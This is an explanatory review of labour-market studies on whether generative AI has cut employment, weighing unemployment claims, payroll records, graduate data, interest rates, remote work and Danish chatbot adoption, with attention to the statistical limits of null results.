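In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues estimated unemployment risk, roughly the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state is claiming unemployment insurance in a given month. US states pay this benefit to people who lose a job, and report each month how many people are claiming it and what kind of work they last did. The researchers combined these reports with employment figures. Their data run from January 2015 to October 2025 and sort workers into 22 broad occupational groups, whose AI exposure scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

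Workers exposed to AI normally have a lower risk than other workers. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, when many exposed workers could work from home, then narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. In the most exposed occupations, risk reached a low in early 2022, started rising months before ChatGPT's release, and stabilised in the quarters after it. If language models had caused the rise, it should have started later and continued as more companies adopted them.

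Averages over longer periods give a more mixed picture.

| Occupation group | Risk in 2015–19 | Risk in 2022 | Risk in 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Business and finance | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Risk was unusually low in 2022, so much of the later rise was a return to normal. Only three of the 22 groups (computing, the arts and law) had a higher average risk in 2023–25 than in 2015–19. But the risk for construction workers stayed below its old level. The risk for office workers was 28% of that for construction workers in 2015–19, 31% in 2022 and 36% in 2023–25. For computing workers, the figures were 33%, 29% and 52%. Relative to construction workers, both groups had about the same risk in 2022 as before the pandemic, and a higher risk afterwards.

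Frank and colleagues also ran a statistical search for the months when the level of risk shifted. It found shifts in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at every level of exposure. In the three most exposed fifths of occupations, it found one more between April and June 2023, when risk flattened or fell. It found none in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but the search required at least 12 months between shifts, so after April 2022 it could not find another before April 2023. The search is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened when ChatGPT arrived. The early rise in the monthly figures is still good evidence that something happened before then.

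The national averages also give every state equal weight and leave out any state that reported no claimants for an occupation group. California reported none for computing workers in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025. Frank and colleagues found the same timing when they dropped California entirely, but we can't tell from that what complete Californian data would have added. California is also one of the few states, with Washington and Alaska, where they found that risk for computing workers rose after ChatGPT's release.

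### Graduates who never got the job

People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims miss graduates whom nobody hired. To include them, Frank and colleagues turned to the LinkedIn profiles of more than ten million people with degrees. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

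job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 took 10% of all jobs started in a month but only 8% of the jobs most exposed to AI, its gap was −20%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. They took more than their share of exposed jobs in the first four months after graduating, and the advantage then faded. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were already doing worse than their predecessors months before ChatGPT came out. They also took less than their share of well-paid jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed. A weak market for graduates in general would explain this better than language models would.

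One apparent effect of AI came from the cutoff date of the job records. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, reversing the usual pattern. The records end in December 2024, so recent classes had less time to find work than earlier ones. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the reversal disappeared for the class of 2023.

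They also matched graduates with university syllabuses from 2017 and earlier. After ChatGPT's release, graduates found jobs slightly faster if their courses had covered more of the tasks that language models can do. If AI had made those skills worthless, one would expect these graduates to have found jobs more slowly. However, the effects are small, and stronger students may have chosen those courses.

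### Young workers on company payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. Their August 2026 edition follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, through June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, 89 remained, and there would have been 110 if their number had kept pace:

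89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment was therefore 19% below this counterfactual baseline, up from 15% in July 2025.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. These workers are a useful but imperfect comparison. A fall in demand for what these occupations produce should have hurt them too, but young workers suffer most when employers stop hiring for any reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring, not from young workers leaving or losing exposed jobs more often. Higher Ed Dive reports that the economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which employers keep the staff they have. The two economists attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

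The link between how people use AI in an occupation and employment of young workers is harder to explain by a general hiring slowdown. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how often users handed over tasks. The association weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Employment of young workers did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly worked with the model.

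The 19% may be too large for the country as a whole, because the firms in the sample are bigger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gaps in the two sources are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs gaining young workers. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may account for some of the difference. Some of the young people missing from ADP's firms may also have found similar work elsewhere.

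### The pandemic boom and its reversal

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found an earlier trend when they compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in a longer panel of firms, which starts in 2018. The table shows employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, in percentage points above or below its 2018–19 level.

| Date | Relative position of exposed jobs |
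|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 |

Young employment in exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to other jobs in the first months of the pandemic, which hurt less exposed jobs more. It has since fallen 30 points, erasing that gain and leaving it 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. This decline was already under way more than two years before ChatGPT.

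How much of the 17-point fall remains to be explained depends on how that decline would have continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the reversal of a boom should stop once things are back to normal, which happened around November 2022. In that case, all 17 points need another explanation. If the decline had instead continued at its earlier rate of 13 points in about 29 months, exposed jobs would have lost another 19 points in the 43 months to June 2026, so none of the fall would be left to attribute to AI.

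The straight line is the worse baseline here because it assumes the decline continues, while a decline from a boom stops once the boom has unwound. It would be reasonable only if some other force had been pulling exposed jobs down since 2020 and kept doing so. Remote work and disrupted schooling, which both started with the pandemic, are candidates. The 2018–19 level may not have been normal either, since the panel has only two years of data from before the pandemic.

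The boom also helps explain the unemployment records. Exposed workers had an unusually low risk of unemployment in early 2022, so some increase would have been likely even if nobody had released a language model.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and then raised them faster than at any time in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these increases are the most plausible reason for the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Higher rates make it more expensive to invest in growth, and a company that stops growing needs fewer new recruits.

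Frank and colleagues tested the idea on unemployment risk. In simplified form, their equation is:

log₁₀(risk) = a·E + b·(E × G) + c·(E × r) + other terms

E is the exposure of the occupation group, from 0 to 1, G is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before, and r is the Federal Reserve's main interest rate in per cent. The coefficient b measures how much more the risk rose for exposed workers after the release, and c measures any difference in how their risk responds to interest rates. Without the c term, b is 0.261, which means that risk rose 82% more in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one, since 10 to the power of 0.261 is 1.82. With the c term, b falls to −0.110 and is no longer statistically significant.

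A researcher who leaves out interest rates could therefore find a large effect of ChatGPT that may not exist. But the result does not show that interest rates caused the rise. The rate was above 3% in only two months before the release and stayed high for most of the period afterwards, so the data can hardly separate the effect of interest rates from that of ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as their central point, because any study that dates AI's arrival to November 2022 has the same problem.

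Their estimate of c may also be too large. It implies that each extra percentage point on the interest rate raised exposed workers' relative risk by almost a third, so a rise from zero to 5% would have multiplied that risk by almost four. In a simpler version of the model, fitted to the whole period without the ChatGPT terms, the same rise multiplies it by about 2.4. The larger figure comes from the years before the release, which include the pandemic, when the Federal Reserve held rates near zero and remote work protected exposed workers. The model probably attributes some of the pandemic's effect to low rates. If the baseline therefore predicts too steep a rise in risk once rates go up, the estimated effect of AI will be too small.

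Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead controlled for how strongly employment in each occupation responded to unexpected interest rate changes before 2020, as estimated by other economists. Occupations such as construction respond strongly, while exposed occupations generally respond less than others. Adding this control barely changed the estimate for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which was −0.178 (about 18 percentage points) instead of −0.179. The control may not remove the full effect of interest rates, because it mostly reflects how rates affect industries that produce goods, and the 2022 increases may have hit software and other office work in ways that earlier increases did not.

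Later data are evidence against interest rates as the main explanation. Rates stopped rising and then fell, yet the shortfall among young workers grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026. A delayed effect of higher rates is possible, but it would have to be getting stronger several years after the increases began.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records linking workers to employers to compare industries within each state. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industry-state groups most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. Exposed industries were not especially sensitive to interest rates.

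In Tucker's data, hiring of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing supports an effect of ChatGPT, but it is a little suspicious because most companies could not yet have installed a language model. Employers may have held back because they expected AI to do the work soon, or something else may have happened in the same months. Some of Tucker's comparisons with older workers also show shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic, so the data don't rule out earlier trends.

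The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the effect may not have been temporary. The rate is hires divided by workers, so it can recover while both numbers remain below their earlier levels. If an industry has 100 young workers and hires 30 a year, its hiring rate is 30%. If it later has 88 and hires 26 a year, the rate is again about 30%, although it has fewer young workers and hires fewer of them.

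### What a control for education removes

Education changes the payroll estimate more than any other control that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried.

| Control added | Estimate for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −0.179 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 |
| Remote work, from job adverts | −0.152 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 |
| All three | −0.080 |

With the education control, the analysis compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones that employ a similar share of graduates. This halves the estimate but also makes it less precise. The margin of error ranges from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 1, which includes both zero and the original estimate of an 18-point loss.

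This control would be the right one if something other than AI had hurt graduates. For example, students who spent part of their education at home during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have become less willing to hire them. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, it most affects jobs that need a degree, and the control would remove part of AI's effect.

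In an invented example, young employment falls by 18% in highly exposed graduate jobs, by 9% in moderately exposed graduate jobs, and not at all in unexposed jobs that need no degree. The estimated effect of AI is 18 points if we compare the first group with the last, but 9 points if we compare the two groups of graduate jobs. We can't tell from these figures which of two explanations is right. AI might have caused all the losses, by doing more of the work in the first group than in the second. Or a weak market for graduates might have removed 9% of the jobs in both groups, with AI removing another 9 points from the highly exposed group.

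Other evidence is mixed. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so trouble among graduates can't be the whole explanation. But the graduating classes that Frank and colleagues followed were losing ground in well-paid jobs of all kinds. They also cite Federal Reserve Bank of New York research showing that, within highly exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior posts fell at similar rates. If AI mainly replaced beginners, the junior adverts should have fallen faster.

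### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. As in the British job adverts that Henseke and colleagues studied, the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

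Their explanation treats a junior employee as an investment:

V_J = (s + λ·V_S) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

V_J is a junior's value to the employer and V_S is a senior's. s is the yearly value of the junior's current work minus its cost, including the time seniors spend on supervision. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, δ is the rate at which they leave, and r is the interest rate. Suppose s is $5,000, V_S is $100,000, λ is 25%, δ is 20% and r is 5%. The junior is then worth $60,000. If people learn more slowly at home and λ falls to 15%, the junior is worth only $50,000, even though the work has not changed. Remote work can also make supervision take longer, which lowers s. Either way, employers have reason to hire more experienced people instead.

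Lambert and Schindler first estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately. A large difference in either one (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into the same equation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that had advertised remote work in 2021–22 later hired a smaller share of juniors. Lambert and Schindler could not run this test for AI because they had no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted it.

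The timing also fits poorly with remote work as the cause. Lambert and Schindler find that the junior share dipped in 2020–21 and then began falling in late 2022, more than two years after offices closed. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* uses the same chart but dates the start of the decline to early 2022. If that date is right, ChatGPT could not have triggered the decline, but blaming remote work would still mean that employers took about two years to change how they hired.

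Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as the payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share after they accounted for remote work. The two studies may disagree because they used different data and defined juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts and defined juniors by the seniority of the post, while the payroll study defined them by age. A 24-year-old hired into a mid-level post counts as junior only in the payroll study.

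Some exposed jobs are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that are hard to do from home, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. Remote work can't explain that directly, but older office software might.

Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning suggests that the pandemic split junior office work into routine tasks that a machine could take over, and earlier research found that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If an office moved its juniors' work into written requests and shared files, and a language model then took over the requests, both changes contributed to the loss of junior jobs. Controlling for remote work would then remove part of AI's effect from the estimate, as controlling for education might.

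### How both studies can be right

Most of the apparent conflict between the unemployment and payroll studies comes from what they measured.

| | Frank and colleagues | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | Workers of all ages who can claim benefits | Workers aged 22–25 |
| Outcome | Share claiming unemployment insurance | Number employed |
| Occupations | 22 broad groups | About 600 |
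| Data end | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Interest rate control | Exposed jobs may respond differently to the current rate | Each occupation's response to past rate changes |

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them aged 22 to 25. Employers cut back on hiring, and the number of young workers falls by 19%, to about 65. Total employment falls by 1.5%. No one has lost a job, so unemployment claims do not rise. The 15 people who would have filled those posts may be working elsewhere, studying or looking for a first job, and few of them can claim unemployment benefits. The claims rate could therefore have stayed steady after 2023 while the shortfall of young workers grew.

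Broad occupation groups can also hide losses. Office and administrative support includes stock clerks, with an exposure score of 0.18, and insurance policy clerks, with 0.83. If claims rose among the insurance clerks and fell among the stock clerks, the group's average might not change. The payroll study can compare such jobs separately, although its numbers for any one occupation and age group are smaller and less reliable.

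The two studies largely agree about experienced workers. The payroll data show no clear shortfall among them, and the unemployment data show no extra risk in exposed jobs after ChatGPT once interest rates are accounted for. Both studies also find that exposed jobs had begun to weaken before the release. They still disagree about why young workers kept losing ground. Frank and colleagues suspect a weak market for graduates, because controlling for education halves the payroll estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider AI a likely contributor but do not claim to have measured its effect.

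The reversal of the pandemic boom explains the weakening before November 2022, but it does not explain well why employment among young workers has kept falling since. Higher interest rates probably added to that fall, especially at first. AI fits the later years better than either, because the gap kept growing as the models improved and more companies used them, and because it is widest where people hand whole tasks to the model. Given the education result, AI could still account for anywhere from a small part of the shortfall to most of it.

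### California's claims data

An effect of AI should appear early in unemployment insurance claims, and California has better data on these. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) links new claims to AI exposure scores, and California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* updates the results every month. They show no statewide surge in claims through May 2026. Exposed workers' share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic.

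According to California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends*, people with a master's degree or doctorate in highly exposed occupations filed about 13,000 unemployment insurance claims in November 2022 and have filed between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023. Claims from graduates in less exposed jobs did not rise comparably, which suggests the cause wasn't a problem common to all graduates. However, Hyman and colleagues found that claims from the two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT.

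Hyman and colleagues found no such earlier trend when they compared exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area with exposed workers in the rest of California. After ChatGPT's release, claims rose more in the Bay Area and stayed higher. They call this some of their strongest evidence, but describe it as an accounting exercise rather than an estimate of AI's effect. They had only one figure per month for each area, so they could not calculate a margin of error.

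People in the Bay Area probably adopted AI first, but the region also has many technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and depend on investors' money. A correction in that industry would produce the same gap between the two regions. According to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026), claims in the information sector, which includes many software and internet companies, have recently returned to their earlier levels. That fits a temporary correction better than a growing effect from AI. But companies that have already cut staff have fewer people left to lay off, and claims in professional services have remained high.

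The Californian figures provide little evidence about the youngest workers. Hyman and colleagues found no clear difference between age groups, but the youngest group they plotted was aged 25 to 35, which excludes most of the payroll study's youngest group. The Next Web (2026) notes that claims also miss gig workers, the self-employed and anyone who never files, and that nobody verifies the job titles people give.

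## What can past downturns and null results rule out?

The studies of young workers described so far take their baseline from the few years before ChatGPT, which the pandemic distorted. Earlier downturns provide another baseline. If young people in the same industries fell just as far behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, a shortfall of that size can arise without language models. Studies that find no effect of AI don't necessarily rule one out, because their methods may be too imprecise to detect real job losses.

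### Young workers after 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ranked US industries by how exposed their 2022 mix of occupations was to AI. They used government employment records for the 21 states with complete data to follow the most exposed fifth through three periods: 2000 to early 2004, 2007 to early 2011, and the year before ChatGPT's release to late 2025.

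The measure is calculated by taking the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and subtracting the change for the same age group in other industries. The same difference for workers aged 35 to 44 is then subtracted from the result. This second step removes anything that hit young and older workers in exposed industries equally, such as falling sales. The table gives changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small.

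| Change in employment | 2000–04 | 2007–11 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent figure of −0.178 is a relative fall of about 16%, between the falls in the two earlier periods.

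In both earlier downturns, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs. This time their number rose by about 2%, although the margin of error includes no change. The main difference is that no general recession took place this time. In the earlier periods, older workers in other industries lost about as many jobs, so recession explains those losses better than exposure does. Relative to other industries, older workers in exposed ones roughly kept pace in both downturns but fell almost 5% behind in the recent period. The 2% rise is therefore weak evidence that the new technology replaces beginners and spares experienced staff.

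### Was 2022–25 a downturn?

Meng and Chen also calculated the same measure for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the 2007–09 recession. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.084 to +0.083, with a median of +0.055. A fall of 0.178 is well outside this range for ordinary years. However, the windows overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests, and Meng and Chen chose this comparison after seeing their main results.

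The size of the unexplained fall depends on which of these histories is the right baseline. If 2022–25 was an ordinary period for exposed industries, we would expect young workers' position to have improved by about 0.055, which leaves a shortfall of 0.233, or about 21%, to explain. If it was a downturn for those industries, the average change in their earlier downturns, −0.181, would account for the whole fall.

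Total US employment grew during the period, which favours the first baseline. But the end of the pandemic hiring boom and higher interest rates may have caused a downturn specific to technology and office employers. In earlier recessions, employers tended to cut routine jobs, so older automation could have caused part of the falls after 2001 and 2008.

A matching pattern in the past neither rules out AI as a cause nor shows that it is one. Employers may hire fewer young people because sales have fallen, borrowing has become more expensive, or software does the work, and each of these can produce a relative fall of about the same size.

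Reduced hiring does not show that AI is the cause either. In 2000–04, weaker hiring contributed −0.143 to the relative change and departures contributed −0.087, almost the same as the recent figures of −0.148 and −0.089. The small remainder of the total includes people aging out of the group. After 2008, departures contributed more than weaker hiring.

This split depends on which hires the analyst counts. Suppose an industry hires 100 people in a quarter and 30 of them leave before the quarter ends. An analyst can record 100 hires and 30 departures, or 70 hires and no departures, and employment rises by 70 either way. The figures above leave out people who are hired and leave within the same quarter. When Meng and Chen included them, hiring contributed only −0.046 to the recent fall and departures contributed −0.191. People who disagree about whether young workers are "not being hired" or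 "leaving faster" may therefore be using different definitions.

Meng and Chen reassigned the exposure scores to industries at random 999 times. Almost no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one when any industry could receive any score, but about 12% did when scores were shuffled only among industries in the same broad sector. The recent fall may therefore reflect trouble in a few sectors more than exposure to AI within them. However, Dominski and colleagues compared occupations instead of industries and still found the decline among young workers within broad groups, so the question remains open.

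### Two answers from one household survey

Meng and Chen used the government's monthly household survey, which records people's occupations, to compare the first ten months of 2022 with the period from July 2025 to September 2026. They found a relative fall of 0.127 in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. This fall reflected missed growth rather than lost jobs. Young people's employment in these occupations hardly changed, while it grew by about 8% in other occupations and older workers' employment in the exposed ones grew by about 9%.

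One method adds up all the workers in each group and compares the totals, which gives an estimate of −0.127. Another gives equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, however few people it contains. Its estimate is −0.020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The percentage fall in total employment can be much larger than the average percentage fall across occupations. In an invented example, one occupation has 900 young workers and loses 90, while nine others have 10 each and lose none. Total employment falls from 990 to 900, or about 9%, but the average fall across the ten occupations is only 1%.

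The total is the more useful figure for counting jobs, but a result that depends on a few large occupations is easier to explain by something else that happened to them. The second method is also flawed, because it drops any combination in which the survey found no young workers and so misses the cases where they disappeared entirely. The industry records have less of this problem. Their estimates are −0.178 by the first method and −0.202 by the second, which makes them the firmer evidence.

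The household result is also fragile because almost any departure from parallel trends could explain it. Its breakdown value, the multiple of the largest earlier divergence that would overturn the result, is at most 0.07.

A researcher who had stopped in June 2025 would have found nothing in this survey. The estimate for November 2022 to June 2025 was −0.018, with a standard error of 0.040. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance between samples.) That looks like a null result, but it says little without the study's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually want a power of 80%, which requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error:

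2.8 × 0.040 ≈ 0.11

The survey could reliably detect a relative fall of about 11% in that period, and would usually have missed one of 5%.

### Danish employers with and without chatbots

US employment data rarely show which employers use AI, but *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has this information for Denmark. In late 2024, the study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support and office clerical work. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024.

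Chatbots were already common. About 43% of employers encouraged workers to use them and only 6% prohibited it. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one every day. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained workers, 93% had used one at work and 28% used one every day.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But they had earned more before chatbots existed, much like the German workers with pencils. Humlum and Vestergaard removed that earlier gap with difference-in-differences and found no detectable effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours. Users' earnings had also been rising slightly faster beforehand. The month-by-month estimates rule out changes larger than 3%, and the estimates that remove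 this earlier trend rule out changes larger than 2%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 version of the paper, had put the limit at 1%, so the update makes a weaker claim about the same finding.

About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks such as checking what the chatbot wrote. This helps explain the result, because saving an hour of work does not remove an hour of employment if the employer has something else for the person to do.

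Everyone in the survey held a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so comparing individual users can't detect people chatbots had already pushed out. Comparing workplaces can detect them, because the official records cover all staff, including those who left. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed no differently from hours elsewhere, again to within 2%.

The Danish data also show a decline in early-career jobs, as in the United States. Early-career workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a level of about 8%. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the share did not fall any faster, and the estimate rules out an extra fall of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, the most that their adoption could have contributed is:

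0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

That is less than a quarter of the decline. If the encouraging workplaces had lost 19% of their young staff, matching the US gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, the share would have dropped by about 1.5 points, which the study would have detected easily.

This null result is the best evidence against the idea that employers who adopt chatbots then stop hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence that AI had nothing to do with the decline in junior hiring, because difference-in-differences cannot detect an effect that adopters and non-adopters share. Suppose 20 companies normally hire 10 juniors each, and half of them adopt a chatbot. If all 20 hire only 8 each because they expect AI to do junior work soon, AI has reduced hiring by 20%, but the difference between the groups is zero.

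Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such shared effects were small. In their model, workplaces that adopt AI affect others only if their own employment changes, and 99.5% of workers who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. But these workers had jobs and were describing their own pay, so they could not have reported a junior post their employer decided not to fill. The model also leaves out employers acting on expectations, even though Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the decline.

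Many workers used chatbots without encouragement, so the comparison is also between more and less use. It ends before companies had AI agents that could finish whole tasks.

### The US mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption across the whole US economy. Its first report, described in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), came out in October 2025. It found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than after the arrival of computers or the internet, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. According to Brookings, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed almost constant for 33 months, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's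 analysis of October 14, 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

The researchers write in the Brookings article that their method could miss a small fire on the stove but would detect it "if the house was burning down". Customer service employment, for example, was about 160,000 jobs below its forecast path in 2025. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the loss would equal less than 0.1% of the country's 170 million jobs and would barely alter the national mix of occupations.

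*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is a narrower study that looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. New graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, so discouragement is unlikely to explain it. But a graduate who fails to get an office job and works in a restaurant counts as employed, and the average for all graduates mixes occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones.

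### How much job loss fits a result near zero?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, used several null results to estimate the most job loss AI could have caused. They started with how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over 20 minutes per hour of use.

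Their benchmark is "full conversion", in which employers turn every saved hour into lower employment. In an economy with 170 million jobs, that would eliminate roughly 2.4 to 3.7 million jobs. This is an extreme case, given how many Danish workers moved on to other tasks. A null result that can't rule out even a loss this large is weak evidence that AI has displaced few people.

The conversion uses one equation:

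Δlog L = −q × D × u

L is employment in an occupation, and u is the occupation's exposure score, based on observed AI use. Multiplying u by D gives the share of working time that people spend with AI. The unknown q is the employment lost per unit of AI time. Under full conversion, q equals the time saved per hour of AI use, which is about 0.36.

Meng and Chen applied this to their own version of a Budget Lab comparison, using the household survey from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations rose by 0.013 relative to the others, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.076. Their figures imply that people in the more exposed occupations spent about 12.8 percentage points more of their working time with AI. The largest loss that fits the interval is then:

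q = 0.050 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 0.39

If every hour saved by AI had cost an hour of employment, relative employment would have fallen by 0.36 × 0.128 ≈ 0.046, or a little under 5%. A fall of that size lies just inside the interval, so an estimate slightly above zero is compatible both with that outcome and with AI having created jobs.

The limit is so close to the benchmark that small choices in the analysis can change the result. In one version, which removes the occupations' trend from 2015 to 2019, Meng and Chen at first excluded full conversion using 499 random resamplings of the data. With almost two million resamplings, the limit moved to 0.38 and they could no longer exclude full conversion.

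The calculation also assumes that AI time rises in proportion to the exposure score. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI time rose only about 23% as steeply as that assumption implies, although the margin of error is wide and the pattern may not hold for single occupations. If the same slope applied to the Budget Lab comparison, the gap in AI time would be about 3 points instead of 12.8. Full conversion would then lower relative employment by only about 1%, and the survey would have almost no chance of detecting it.

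A separate test used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025. Employment fell by 0.007 for each standard deviation of exposure, with an interval from −0.022 to +0.008. Full conversion implies a fall of 0.012 to 0.014, which is again inside the interval. Excluding a fall of that size at the same estimate would require a standard error 51% to 64% smaller, and therefore roughly four to eight times as much independent data.

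Meng and Chen ran the same regression on 2016–19 as a placebo. It gave +0.010, with an interval from −0.014 to +0.034, so the method did not find a false decline before ChatGPT. But both versions compare occupations only with others in the same broad group. Without that restriction, the decline for 2022–25 is a statistically clear 0.027, and the placebo also turns negative:

| | 2022–25 | 2016–19 placebo |
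|---|---|---|
| Within broad occupation groups | −0.007 | +0.010 |
| Across all occupations | −0.027 | −0.016 |

More than half of the −0.027 could reflect the older trend rather than AI. Subtracting the placebo leaves about −0.011, close to what full conversion implies. The margin of error on that difference also includes zero, so the result supports neither a large effect nor the absence of one.

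### What each study could have missed

The Danish study is more informative about young workers than these US comparisons. Encouragement from employers raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot by about 35 percentage points, and users saved about 3% of their time, so workplaces that encouraged use saved about 1% more of their total hours. The largest loss of early-career jobs consistent with the results is about 0.36% of all jobs at those workplaces, if the number of older workers stayed the same. By this calculation, from Meng and Chen, at most about a third of the saved time can have turned into lost junior jobs.

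The Danish study's limit on the fall in total hours is much less informative than its precision suggests. It rules out a fall of more than 2%, but hours would have fallen by only about 1% even if all the time saved with AI had turned into fewer hours worked, so the study could have missed that effect.

| Comparison | Largest relative fall that fits the result |
|---|---|
| Danish workplaces, total hours | 2% |
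| Danish workplaces, early-career jobs | About 4% of those jobs |
| 686 US occupations, per standard deviation of exposure | 2% |
| US household survey, Budget Lab comparison, all ages | 5% |
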